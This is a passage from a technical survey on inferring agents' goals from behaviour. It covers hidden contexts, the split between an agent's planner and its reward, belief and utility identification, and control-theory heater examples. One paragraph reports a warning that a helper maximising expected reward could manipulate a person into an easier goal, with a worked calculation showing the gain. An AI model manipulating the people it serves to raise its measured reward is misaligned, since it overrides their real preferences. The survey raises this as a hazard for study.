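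Many contexts fall between these extremes and change gradually or occasionally. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ada-Diffuser* that four consecutive observations of states and actions (two before the present step, the present one and the next) are enough to identify the probability of each possible hidden context at the present step, up to an invertible relabelling. The theorem applies to contexts whose next value depends on the present one, whether they affect the reward, the dynamics or both.

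The theorem has three conditions. First, each step of the process must depend on the past only through the previous step. Second, different distributions at one end of a block must lead to different distributions at the other end. Third, any two contexts must have distinguishable effects on how one observation follows another. A lamp that takes a new random colour before every action violates the second condition, because the two ends of a block are then unrelated (another derivation).

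Four is the length of each block, and the observer still needs a great many blocks to learn the frequencies of all possible ones. The result is a probability, so the context of a particular block may remain uncertain. For example, four actions that end west, west, east and west could have occurred under either colour. Feng and colleagues consider their conditions mild and checked them on simulated robots in a changing wind. Wind alters the dynamics, so this is only indirect evidence that the conditions hold when a hidden context alters the goal.

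### Mistakes or missing information

In practice an observer often doesn't know whether anything is hidden. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, it looks as though B is the better treatment and the doctors are wrong 25% of the time. But the doctors could equally be right and the records incomplete. Benac and colleagues note that the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the data more.

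With only one decision per patient, the data can't change the prior odds, because both explanations predict the same frequencies. Repeated decisions can help distinguish them. The doctors will choose A every time for the quarter of patients whose blood pressure stays low through ten decisions. If errors were independent, they would choose A all ten times for about one patient in a million (also a derivation).

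Benac and colleagues assume that the experts are nearly optimal and ask how much information must be missing. Their method first fits one reward function to all the recorded data. It then holds that function fixed and looks for the smallest adjustment to each patient's reward that makes the remaining decisions look optimal. Each adjustment counts once per patient rather than once per decision, so the method favours explanations based on a persistent hidden fact over those based on a series of unrelated exceptions.

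Without a penalty on their size, the adjustments could encode every action the doctors took, which would be another trivial goal map. The size also needs a fixed scale, since otherwise one could shrink the hidden factor and enlarge its effect without changing the reward. The method estimates how much information must be missing if the doctors are as good as assumed, but it doesn't recover that information. Real mistakes by the doctors would inflate the estimate.

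### Hidden preferences in simulators and at sea

In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on an unlabelled mixture of demonstrations with different goals. One network infers a hidden context from a demonstration, and another maps that context to a reward. The reward network could otherwise ignore the context, so the training objective includes a mutual-information term that is higher when the context is easier to guess from the behaviour produced under it.

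After training, the method could infer the reward for a new goal from a single demonstration. In one test, the demonstration showed the way to a new target in a maze, and the researchers then moved the barrier to the other side. A new agent trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4. A method with no context variable scored −29.1, because it had learned an average reward across all the targets. Copying the demonstrated behaviour also failed.

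The researchers had built the different goals into these simulations. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) examined whether hidden contexts also explain the behaviour of real ships. They used 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic over nine seasons, and divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 km wide. At each step, a model predicted which neighbouring cell a ship would enter. All the models received data on the sea ice, the weather, the ship's destination and its registered characteristics.

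Testing the two changes one at a time separates the effect of a more complex reward from the effect of a hidden context. Replacing a linear reward with a neural network, still shared by all ships, raised the average likelihood of the moves made by unfamiliar ships by 50.9%. Then adding a hidden context for each ship, inferred from three of its other voyages, lowered that likelihood by 16.5%.

The model used the hidden context, since changing it alone altered the reward 60% as much as changing the entire input did. But a linear formula could predict the ships' registered characteristics from the context fairly well (R² = 0.63), so it mostly repeated information already in the input. Removing those characteristics from the input did not make the context useful either. Ships differed from one another, but most of the differences shrank when the researchers compared voyages on the same route.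 The variation in speed between ships, relative to the variation within each ship's voyages, fell from 3.66 to 0.44.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues therefore recommend controlling for everything visible before adding a hidden context, and then checking whether any differences between agents remain. The advice is sound, but the 16.5% drop makes their result look more clear-cut than it is. The original 2019 software, which also infers a context for each ship, predicted moves better than any of the other reward models, though it differed from them in other ways as well. A new agent trained on its reward reached the destination only 35% of the time, with large differences between runs.

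The study also looked for preferences that belong to a ship and stay the same from voyage to voyage. Sequence models that used the earlier part of the same voyage predicted the next move best. They may have learned an intention specific to that voyage, or simply the ship's tendency to keep going in the same direction. Because the models covered only the choice of direction, they could not capture any hidden preference for speed.

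## When skill, noise or beliefs also change with context

Even methods that allow for bad planning start from a model of how the agent behaves. The observer assumes that the agent acts optimally, acts with a certain level of noise, or searches for plans only to a limited extent, and usually applies the same model under every lamp colour. Without such a model, the observer has to infer both what the agent wants and how well it pursues it from the same record of behaviour.

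### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat an agent's reward function R and its planner p as two separate unknowns. The planner is the agent's rule for turning a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. Their observer already knows the environment and the agent's exact policy π. A planner and reward function fit that policy if p(R) = π, where p(R) is the policy the planner produces from R.

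Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives is enough. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Three pairs fit every policy, and none of them is a credible account of an agent. The table applies them to the agent in the house that goes west under a red lamp and east under a blue one. (As before, the calculations and examples set in the house are derivations.)

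| Planner | Reward | Resulting account of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy for any reward | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing and moves out of habit |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action it takes, 0 for the others | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action it takes, 0 for the others | It wants to avoid everything it does and fails every time |

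The greedy pair contains the trivial goal map. The other two are new, because they need a planner that doesn't try to maximise reward.

This ambiguity is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. For example, if a helper has to put the agent in one of two rooms, and the rewards lie between −1 and 1, the wrong room can give the agent 2 less than the right one. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other method can guarantee a smaller one.

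A Bayesian observer has the same problem. The probability of a policy given a reward is an average over planners, so the observer must assign a probability to each planner before calculating it.

### Why more environments do not help

Amin and Singh removed experimental unidentifiability by watching the agent in more environments. This works only if the planner is known, because an observer can treat the environment as part of the state, as with the lamp's colour. The agent's behaviour in all environments then forms a single large policy, and Theorem 1 applies to it too.

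Observing a soft-optimal agent at two discount factors was enough to establish that being in the east room was worth 1.54 to it. But an agent for which the east room is worth −1.54, and which plans as if every reward had the opposite sign, behaves identically at both discount factors and in any other house. The rank test can't distinguish these agents because it assumes soft-optimality.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

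A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object.

1. Any pair that fits gives a program for the policy, because a short extra instruction applies the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce each of the three degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for example, needs a loop over the actions and a check of which one the policy takes.
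3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. If the shortest takes 10,000 bits and the conversions add at most 50, no degenerate pair takes more than 10,050.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't determine the sign of the reward either. If a planner and a reward together fit the behaviour, they still fit when both are reversed, and reversing them takes only a few instructions.

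These results show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, without proving it, that the pair people would find reasonable is further away, and they support this with informal arguments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to include the size of every such bias. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and individuals sometimes change their minds about it, so a reasonable account contains choices that the person's behaviour doesn't determine.

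Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if the measure also counts running time. Limiting only the planner's complexity does not exclude the greedy pair, which has a very simple planner, and limiting only the reward's complexity does not exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but not an agent that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others.

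The argument has weak points. It depends on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, because a contrived language could encode the reasonable pair as a single symbol. A "slightly longer" pair can also be far less probable. Under a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit, 50 extra bits make a pair about 10¹⁵ times less probable. The theorem bounds the gap in length, but an observer needs to know which pair is shorter, and by how much.

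A more serious worry is that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists split the history of a system into laws and initial conditions. A "law" that simply lists the whole history needs no initial conditions, but nobody prefers it, because the true laws make the history much shorter to describe. Something similar could hold for a person. If behaviour really does come from a compact reward and a compact set of biases, the shortest program for the behaviour probably computes it from that reward and those biases. The degenerate pairs would then contain that program, so the reasonable pair would be about as short as they are, contrary to the conjecture.

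This argument weakens the claim that simplicity favours the wrong answer. But simplicity alone still can't identify the reward, because the observer would have to examine the program and decide which part of it is the reward. The argument also assumes that the person has a compact reward to find, which is far from obvious.

### What an observer has to add

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Theorem 1 applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One plausible example is that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

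An observer could also look inside the agent. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident play that he has the better hand. These opposite rewards both explain the call. An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure could see whether she calls when she thinks her chance of winning is above or below one half. But the observer would need further assumptions to identify which quantity in her head represents that chance.

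Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner from data. They used a differentiable planner, which an algorithm can adjust gradually to match the demonstrations. Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a differentiable one reduced accuracy far more than learning the planner improved it. They recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

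Learning a planner still requires normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that researchers have either assumed that the planner is close to noisy rationality or trained it on examples where the reward is known. The second approach would work for the lamp if the observer knew the agent's goal under red. The observer could learn the planner there and use it to infer the goal under blue, provided the agent plans the same way under both colours. This reverses the usual exclusion restriction, since the context may change what the agent wants but not how it plans.

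A bias that the observer knows about can even help the observer infer what someone wants. *Human Irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which reaching either of two rewards means risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer can't tell which is larger. An optimist heads for the larger one. By the same logic, an observer who mistook the optimist for a rational person would conclude that falling into the hole isn't so bad.

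### Four reasons for a change of behaviour

A goal map attributes the difference between red and blue behaviour to the goal, but the planner could equally well have changed. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse such a case, where the state includes a variable that is 0 or 1, never changes during an episode and affects only the person's policy. This variable is a context in the terms used here. When it is 0, the person behaves normally. When it is 1, somebody has manipulated them, perhaps with advertising or drugs, and they do whatever is best for some other reward.

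In one pair that fits, the person is rational and has two goals, one for each value of the context. In another, the person has one constant goal but no longer plans rationally for it when the context is 1. Both pairs produce exactly the same behaviour. That behaviour rules out only a person who is rational throughout and never changes goals.

The choice between the two accounts matters if a helper can bring about the second context. Suppose the person's ordinary goal can earn at most 1. By manipulating the person, the helper could replace it with an easy goal that earns 10, and the ordinary goal would still earn 0.9. If the helper gives the two-goal account a probability of 5%, manipulation has an expected value of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1.355, compared with 1 for leaving the person alone. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a helper who maximises expected reward may therefore override people's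 preferences.

A change in noise is the simplest alternative explanation to a new goal, because a soft-optimal policy depends only on differences in value divided by the noise level λ. An agent that goes west less reliably under blue may care less about the west room, or its choices may just be noisier.

In the two-room house, noise alone cannot make an agent that prefers the west room go there less than half the time, so a reversal must have some other cause. But in some other houses, a rise in noise alone can reverse an agent's choices. The entropy bonus makes places with many options attractive, and a larger λ makes them more so. A soft-optimal agent may therefore choose a worse action more often than a better one, as Skalse and Abate point out.

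Lower skill can also look like a new goal. Suppose a corridor leads to the west room, which pays 1 per step, while everywhere else pays nothing and γ is 0.9. Under red, the agent walks to the west room from any distance. Under blue, it does so only from three steps away or less, and otherwise stays put. Perhaps it still wants the same thing, but in blue light it can plan only three moves ahead. Or perhaps it plans perfectly under both colours, but under blue each step of walking costs it 2:

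| Steps to the west room | Value of getting there | Cost of walking | Total | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.10 | 3.80 | 4.30 | walks |
| 3 | 7.29 | 5.42 | 1.87 | walks |
| 4 | 6.56 | 6.88 | −0.32 | stays |
| 5 | 5.90 | 8.19 | −2.29 | stays |

The two explanations fit the same data at every distance, but an experiment can separate them. If a known payment doubles the value of the west room, the perfect planner will now walk from up to six steps away, while the short-sighted one still won't walk from even four. But if the agent walks from four steps away, the observer can't conclude that its goal changed with the lamp, because a planner that looks further ahead when more is at stake would do the same. Additional environments can eliminate explanations only from a list that someone has already drawn up.

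Finally, the agent may believe different things under the two colours. Suppose it only ever wants tea, and thinks the tea is in the west room when the lamp is red and in the east room when it is blue. It behaves just like an agent with two goals. While the lamp is blue, an observer could open both doors and let the agent see that the tea is in the west room. If it goes west, a false belief is the better explanation. If it still goes east, its goal may have changed, or it may not trust what it sees.

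### Beliefs about which context is coming

Beliefs cause another problem when the agent has to act before it knows the context. When a red lamp had a 70% chance of staying red, going east meant that the agent cared more than 7/3 times as much about the blue goal as about the red one. That calculation assumed that the agent believes the chance is 70%. If it thinks the chance is 50%, going east shows only that it cares more about the blue goal than the red one.

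Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, where a "state" is a way the world may turn out, such as the colour of the lamp. Suppose an agent chooses, before it knows the colour, between tickets that pay out under red and tickets that pay out under blue. A ticket is worth the probability of its colour times the utility of a payment under that colour.

| Probability of red | Probability of blue | Utility of a payment under red | Utility of a payment under blue | Value of a red ticket | Value of a blue ticket |
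|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three agents make the same choice from any set of tickets. The first thinks the colours are equally likely but values a payment twice as much under red, while the second values payments equally under each colour but thinks red is twice as likely. Leonard Savage's classic theory derives an agent's probabilities from its bets, but it selects the second agent only by convention. His axioms require better prizes to remain better in every state, and all three agents meet that requirement.

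Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, distinguishes four types of state-dependent utility and sets out a general strategy for identifying beliefs despite them. The strategy relies on preferences that can't be observed in choices, which Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind had proposed using in 1983. For example, an observer could ask the agent which ticket it would prefer if both colours were equally likely. The first agent would prefer the red ticket and the second would be indifferent. Baccelli argues that every complete solution must use preferences of this kind. If that is right, an observer who sees only behaviour can't fully solve the problem of identifying beliefs.

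Jacques Drèze's remedy uses only choices, but it requires an agent that can influence which state occurs. Suppose the agent holds one ticket of each colour, so it receives a payment x whichever colour occurs, and some effort would raise the probability of red by 0.1. The first agent gains 0.1 × (2x − x) = 0.1x from the effort, so it will work harder for red when x is larger. The second agent gains nothing. The observer can distinguish this effect from a fixed liking for red light, which doesn't grow with x. Like the effort, the switch in the house lets the agent's choices depend on how it compares the colours.

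Another remedy adds a second event that the agent doesn't care about. Suppose a bell sometimes rings after the lamp comes on. The observer offers tickets that pay if the lamp is red and the bell rings, and others that pay if it is red and the bell stays silent. The probability and utility of red affect both tickets equally, so they cancel, and the observer can infer from the agent's choices how likely it thinks the bell is to ring when the lamp is red. Suppose that probability is 90% for red and 30% for blue. If the agent also knows that the bell rings in 60% of all episodes, its probability p for red must satisfy 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6, so p is 1/2. The first row of the table is then correct. This method depends on another exclusion restriction, that the bell is evidence about the colour but doesn't change what a payment is worth to the agent.

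In a later reappraisal, Baccelli finds that the problem affects some models of belief more than others and is arguably solvable even for agents that can't influence the state. But *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) adds the complication that utility may depend on the act as well as the state. In Drèze's test, for example, an agent might enjoy a payment more because it had worked for it. Its effort would then increase with x even if it valued payments equally under both colours.

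### Which errors are tolerable

Since no behavioural model is exactly right, an observer needs to know which errors do little damage. Skalse and Abate study an observer who assumes one model while the agent follows another. They call the observer's model robust if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one. Their stricter standard of equivalence requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, and the looser one requires only that they have the same optimal policies.

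An error in the noise level passes the stricter test. An observer who assumes the wrong λ for a soft-optimal agent multiplies the whole reward by a positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The same holds for a Boltzmann-rational agent. Skalse and Abate prove that no other error in either model passes this test.

The Boltzmann-rational model is much more robust by the looser standard. It leads to the right optimal policies for any agent that takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. An observer who only wants to know the agent's target under each lamp can therefore use the model even if the amount of noise differs from state to state, and so from colour to colour.

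A wrong assumption about λ matters once the observer uses the inferred reward in a different setting. Suppose the agent cares equally about both targets, but its λ is 1 under red and 0.5 under blue. An observer who has seen it only under lamps of fixed colour, and assumes λ is 1 under both, will infer that the blue goal is twice as strong. Now suppose a red lamp has a 60% chance of staying red and a 40% chance of turning blue. The observer compares 0.6 × 1 with 0.4 × 2 and expects the agent to go east, but the agent compares 0.6 with 0.4 and mostly goes west.

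Assuming exact optimality is riskier because this model tolerates no errors by either standard. It links each policy to exactly one group of rewards with the same optimal actions. If the agent deviates at all from optimal behaviour, the observer either finds no reward that fits or infers the wrong group.

Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities are even more troublesome, because none of the standard models is robust to even small errors in them. Skalse and Abate also measure the resulting error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank policies the same way, to 1, for opposite rewards. Even if the assumed discount factor is almost right, no limit below 0.5 on this error holds in general.

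In the house example, a small error about the discount factor can lead the observer to a badly wrong reward. The agent goes east with probability 0.8 and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer believes the discount factor is 0.89. One of the rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly at 0.89 has v(east) = −200. With the true discount factor, the log-odds of going east under this reward are 1.39 − 0.01 × 200 = −0.61, so an agent with this reward would go east only 35% of the time, not 80%.

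The same applies to transition probabilities. In the sticking-door example, large rewards that cancel out at one rate of sticking can have a large average at a slightly different rate.

Both cases rely on enormous rewards that cancel almost exactly. An observer who can rule out such rewards is much safer. For example, if the reward depends only on the room, a belief of 0.89 instead of 0.9 changes the inferred value of the east room from 1.54 to 1.56. The theorems concern the worst reward that fits the behaviour, so they matter most to an observer who has no reason to prefer one fitting reward to another.

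Small errors in the observed policy can be just as misleading. An agent that values the east room 0.01 more than the west room goes east 50.2% of the time, and one with the opposite preference goes east 49.8% of the time. An observer who mistakes one for the other infers a completely reversed reward. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this weakness, but they add that the proof concerns only agents that are nearly indifferent. An observer can reasonably set such agents aside, which for a goal map means not inferring a reversal in a context where the agent barely prefers one room to the other.

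### Inferring preferences and beliefs together

Rawat and Rust survey how economists handle the full problem, in which the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor are all unknown. The house example has nine unknowns (four rewards, four probabilities for where an action leads and one discount factor), but the policy provides only two numbers. If all nine unknowns can change with the lamp's colour, a second colour raises the totals to eighteen unknowns and four numbers.

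Researchers usually handle this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and warn that newer methods often depend on it implicitly. Some algorithms learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating the probabilities, but they still rely on the assumption that the agent's expectations matched those records.

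An observer who already knows the goal can use behaviour to infer beliefs instead. Professional tennis players want to win the game, so researchers in one study that Rawat and Rust describe modelled them as receiving a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how players thought serve direction would affect their chances. They attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. This method works because the players' goal is not in serious doubt, so it would not work for an agent whose goal might change with the court surface.

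Some models try to infer an agent's goals together with its beliefs or its limits on information. In models of rational inattention, information is costly, so the agent decides how closely to look before it acts. The observer tests whether any combination of reward and information cost explains the agent's choices. On this view, an agent that becomes less reliable under a blue lamp may simply find it harder to see. Cognitive scientists have built related models of how people infer someone's beliefs and desires together. These models assume that the agent plans sensibly from its beliefs, which may be false.

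All these models still assume that the agent chooses the best actions given its beliefs. Rawat and Rust doubt this for people, since chess programs now beat every human player at a game whose reward is perfectly clear. They found relatively little work on how to infer the rewards of agents with limited abilities, or on how to tell whether such an agent failed because of bad planning or false beliefs.

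## Measuring outcomes relative to an inferred goal

An observer who has estimated an agent's target in each context can measure how far each outcome is from that target. If g(c) is the target in context c and y is the outcome, the deviation is y − g(c). In the two-room house, the agent seemed to end up anywhere until we measured outcomes this way and saw that it always reached its target. This worked because we knew the targets from the start. An observer usually has to infer the targets from outcomes and then judge those same outcomes against them, which can easily become circular.

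Taking the average outcome in each context as the target is the most circular choice, because the deviations then average zero in every context, whatever produced the outcomes. An unheated room at 10 degrees one day and 14 the next has an average of 12 and deviations of −2 and 2, even though it has no goal. The average also hides any consistent shortfall, such as that of an agent that dislikes effort.

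### A heater that saves fuel

Suppose a room would settle at temperature d without heating, and a heater adds a push a, so that the room settles at y = d + a. The heater chooses the push that makes

3(y − g)² + a²

as small as possible. The first term penalises missing the target g, and the second is the cost of fuel. (The heater comes from no published paper, and the calculations on it are derivations.) At the minimum, a slightly bigger push would save exactly as much on the first term as it adds to the second, which gives a = 3(g − y). Substituting y − d for a gives

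y = 0.75g + 0.25d.

The heater closes three quarters of the gap between d and its target. A lamp's colour sets the target, which is 20 degrees for red and 24 for blue.

| Lamp | Without heating | With heating | Deviation from the context's average | Deviation from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 10 | 17.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| red | 14 | 18.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| blue | 10 | 20.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
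| blue | 14 | 21.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

In the same weather, the room averages 3 degrees warmer under blue than under red, although the goals differ by 4 degrees. An observer who took these averages as the goals would infer 18 degrees for red and 21 for blue, which are both too low and too close together.

To do better, the observer has to find out how much weight the heater gives to fuel use relative to missing the target. Let k be the weight on missing the target. At the minimum, g = y + a/k, so the target is above the observed temperature by the push divided by k. The observer can see y and d and calculate a from them, but doesn't know that k is 3. The next table shows the target that each value of k implies under the red lamp.

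| Weight k | Target implied when d = 10 | Target implied when d = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 23 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 18.75 | 19.25 |
| unlimited (fuel costs nothing) | 17.5 | 18.5 |

A single reading at d = 10 fits any target from 17.5 upwards, because a heater with a low target and cheap fuel can give the same reading as one with a high target and expensive fuel. The second reading distinguishes them, because only k = 3 gives the same target on both days. Under the blue lamp, the same calculation gives a target of 24. If the observer assumes that the lamp doesn't affect the cost of fuel, then k is still 3 and one blue reading is enough, since 20.5 + 10.5/3 = 24.

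This works only if the disturbance varies within a context. Suppose the lamp is red only on days when d is 10 and blue only on days when d is 14. The readings are then 17.5 and 21.5, and the push is 7.5 both times. A heater jammed at 7.5 and unaffected by the lamp or the room would produce the same readings. If the pairing is reversed, the readings are 18.5 under red and 20.5 under blue. These show that the heater responds to something, but the inferred gap between the two goals can be 2 degrees (if fuel costs nothing), 4 (if k is 3) or 8 (if k is 1).

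### The same readings from a moving target

The argument for k = 3 relies on the target under red being the same on both days. The bottom row of the table describes a heater that always hits its target exactly, regardless of fuel use, but whose target is 15 + 0.25d. Under the red lamp it produces 17.5 and 18.5, with the same pushes as the fuel-saving heater. The two heaters would also match at every other value of d, so more readings of the same kind can't distinguish them.

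The top row shows a third possibility, a heater that gives considerable weight to fuel use and has a target of 30 − 0.5d. Each value of k has its own rule for how the target moves, and all of these rules fit the readings equally well. The exclusion restriction singles out 20 degrees. Here, it is the assumption that the disturbance changes how hard the target is to reach but not the target itself.

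A moving target is plausible, because people dress for the weather and may well want a warmer room on a warmer day. The choice of target also affects how we judge the heater, which misses the fixed target by 2.5 degrees when d is 10 but never misses the moving one.

In the extreme case, the target moves one-for-one with the disturbance d. A system that perfectly tracks d + 5 always pushes by 5, like a heater with no thermostat, and one that perfectly tracks d never pushes. Neither opposes the disturbance, so we would say from their behaviour that they control nothing.

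### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Psychologists who study behaviour as a form of control have worked on this problem for decades. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) lists four blunders that had delayed the revolution cybernetics promised in psychology. One was the failure to describe control from the behaving system's point of view, which goal-relative coordinates are also meant to do. *DEMO1* (Powers, 1990), a later teaching guide, describes control as bringing some aspect of the world to a specific state. No single action will always do this, because disturbances are unpredictable. Since the actions have to vary, an observer should look instead for what they keep steady.

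Powers's test for the controlled variable turns this into a procedure. The observer guesses which variable the system controls, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the disturbance, then applies the disturbance and compares the actual change with the prediction. Raising d from 10 to 14 would warm an unheated room by 4 degrees. The heated room warms by 1 degree, so something is cancelling three quarters of the disturbance's effect. The observer then checks that the heater is responsible, since thick walls can also keep a room's temperature steady.

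Correlations in passive records are a poor substitute. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows that in control systems, variables with strong causal links can have correlations indistinguishable from zero, while variables with no direct link can have very high correlations. For example, when a heater holds a room at 20 degrees almost perfectly, the heater's push and the weather both affect the room strongly, but the room's temperature hardly varies, so it correlates with neither. The push and the weather correlate almost perfectly with each other, even if the heater senses the weather only through the room. Kennaway concludes that methods of causal analysis cannot be used on such systems if they assume that causally connected variables correlate.

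However, the test can wrongly favour the moving target. The room's temperature passes only partly, since a quarter of the disturbance gets through, while y − 0.25d passes perfectly because it is 15 on every day with a red lamp. An observer who kept searching for the best-protected variable would therefore choose the moving target, even if the heater was really saving fuel. Such a search always finds a constant quantity when the outcome is linear in d. Even in the unheated room, y − d never changes. The trivial goal map has the same problem, except that there the observer makes up a reward instead of a variable.

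Some defenders of control theory would consider the moving target normal. In *Control Theory*, Mary Powers (1994) describes an organism as a hierarchy of control systems in which the reference state, her term for the target, is not fixed. Targets at the lower levels, such as those that move muscles, vary continually. If she is right, the exclusion restriction will often fail for low-level variables. When someone walks over rough ground, the targets for their leg muscles presumably change with every stone, while their destination stays the same.

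### What could support the restriction

As a first step, the observer can randomise the disturbance d, for example by tossing a coin, so that it is independent of anything else that affects the target. In a record of natural weather, the effect of cold is mixed with the effect of the owner, who may be at home on cold days and turn the dial up. Randomisation does not stop the heater from responding to d itself, so a heater with an outdoor thermometer and a target of 15 + 0.25d will still follow that rule.

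A disturbance that the agent cannot sense is more informative. Suppose d is 10 and somebody hides a small stove in the room, which adds 4 degrees without affecting the outdoor thermometer. The fuel-saving heater needs less push to reach any given temperature, just as it would on a milder day, and settles at 18.5. The heater that sets its target by the outdoor thermometer still aims for 17.5 and reaches it, so the readings now differ by one degree. This test can still fail to tell the two kinds of heater apart, because a heater can subtract its own push from the room's temperature to work out the total disturbance, stove included. If it sets its target by that total, it also settles at 18.5.

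The observer can also change how much a given push warms the room. With an element twice as strong, the room settles at y = d + 2a for the same cost of a². The fuel-saving heater now reaches 19.2 degrees when d is 10 and 19.5 when d is 14, much closer to 20 than before. The perfect tracker stays at 17.5 and 18.5. This experiment has its own exclusion restriction, which is that the strength of the element doesn't affect the target. A fixed target of 20 and a weight of 3 predict all the results in advance. A sceptic could also fit every reading with a target that depends on both the weather and the element, but would have to add to the formula after each result.

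Evidence about how the target is set may be better than any of these experiments. If the heater has a dial set to 20 and no outdoor thermometer, its target almost certainly doesn't depend on the outdoor temperature. People and animals seldom have anything like a dial, so the observer has to reason from what they could have known at the time. Goals that an agent received before the disturbance and has had no chance to revise are the safest candidates.

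### Which distances mean something

Suppose the restriction holds and the target is 20. The deviation of −2.5 degrees is then a meaningful number, but it is a distance in degrees. It doesn't tell us how much the heater minds. Multiplying the whole cost by 100 changes nothing the heater does. Nor does replacing the cost with

27(y − g)⁴ + a⁴,

which also leads to a = 3(g − y), and so to the same temperature in any weather. Under the original cost, missing by 2 degrees is 4 times as bad as missing by 1. Under the new one, it is 16 times as bad. The two heaters have the same target and the same deviations but disagree about every comparison between one miss and another.

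Even the inferred target depends on the assumed cost. If a pilot light provides the first 3 degrees of push at no cost, and the cost is 3(y − g)² + (a − 3)², the same readings imply a target of 19 instead of 20. The heater might also have no single best temperature. If all temperatures from 20 upwards are equally good, it behaves in cold weather exactly as if its target were 20. To tell the difference, the observer would have to warm the room above 20 degrees. If the room would stand at 30 degrees on its own, a heater that can also cool and has a target of exactly 20 brings it down to 22.5, while one with a target of at least 20 leaves it alone.

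When actions have lasting effects, an agent need not settle where its reward is highest, as the blue-lamp agent with the loan showed. Cao and colleagues trace the problem of inferring reward from behaviour back to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its quadratic cost. They answer the question for a soft-optimal agent that controls a single number, with a quadratic reward and actions that have a linear effect. Observing one policy leaves two of the reward's coefficients undetermined, besides the usual constant, because the policy does not fix the slope and curvature of the value function.

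The free slope alone can move the peak of the reward (another derivation). Suppose the room now keeps its heat, so that each push adds permanently to its temperature. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1. Each push closes, on average, half the remaining gap to 20 degrees, with a variance of 1. The simplest reward that fits is the logarithm of the policy, which peaks at 20 degrees when the agent makes no push. Suppose the reward at each step also increases by 1 for each degree of room temperature and decreases by 9 for each degree of push. Each degree gained then adds a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 over later steps, which exactly cancels the 9 subtracted for the push. The agent still settles around 20 degrees, as before, but the reward for making no push now peaks at 24.

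A second discount factor removes this freedom. At 0.5, an extra degree adds only 1 to the reward in later steps, so an agent with the altered reward would let the room cool to about 9 degrees, while an agent with the original reward would stay around 20. Cao and colleagues prove that in this linear-quadratic setting two different discount factors always identify the quadratic reward up to a constant. A change in the dynamics can also identify the reward, unless it leaves the same combinations of coefficients free. The observer then recovers the location of the peak and, if they know λ, differences in reward within that context, because the agent's noise sets the scale.

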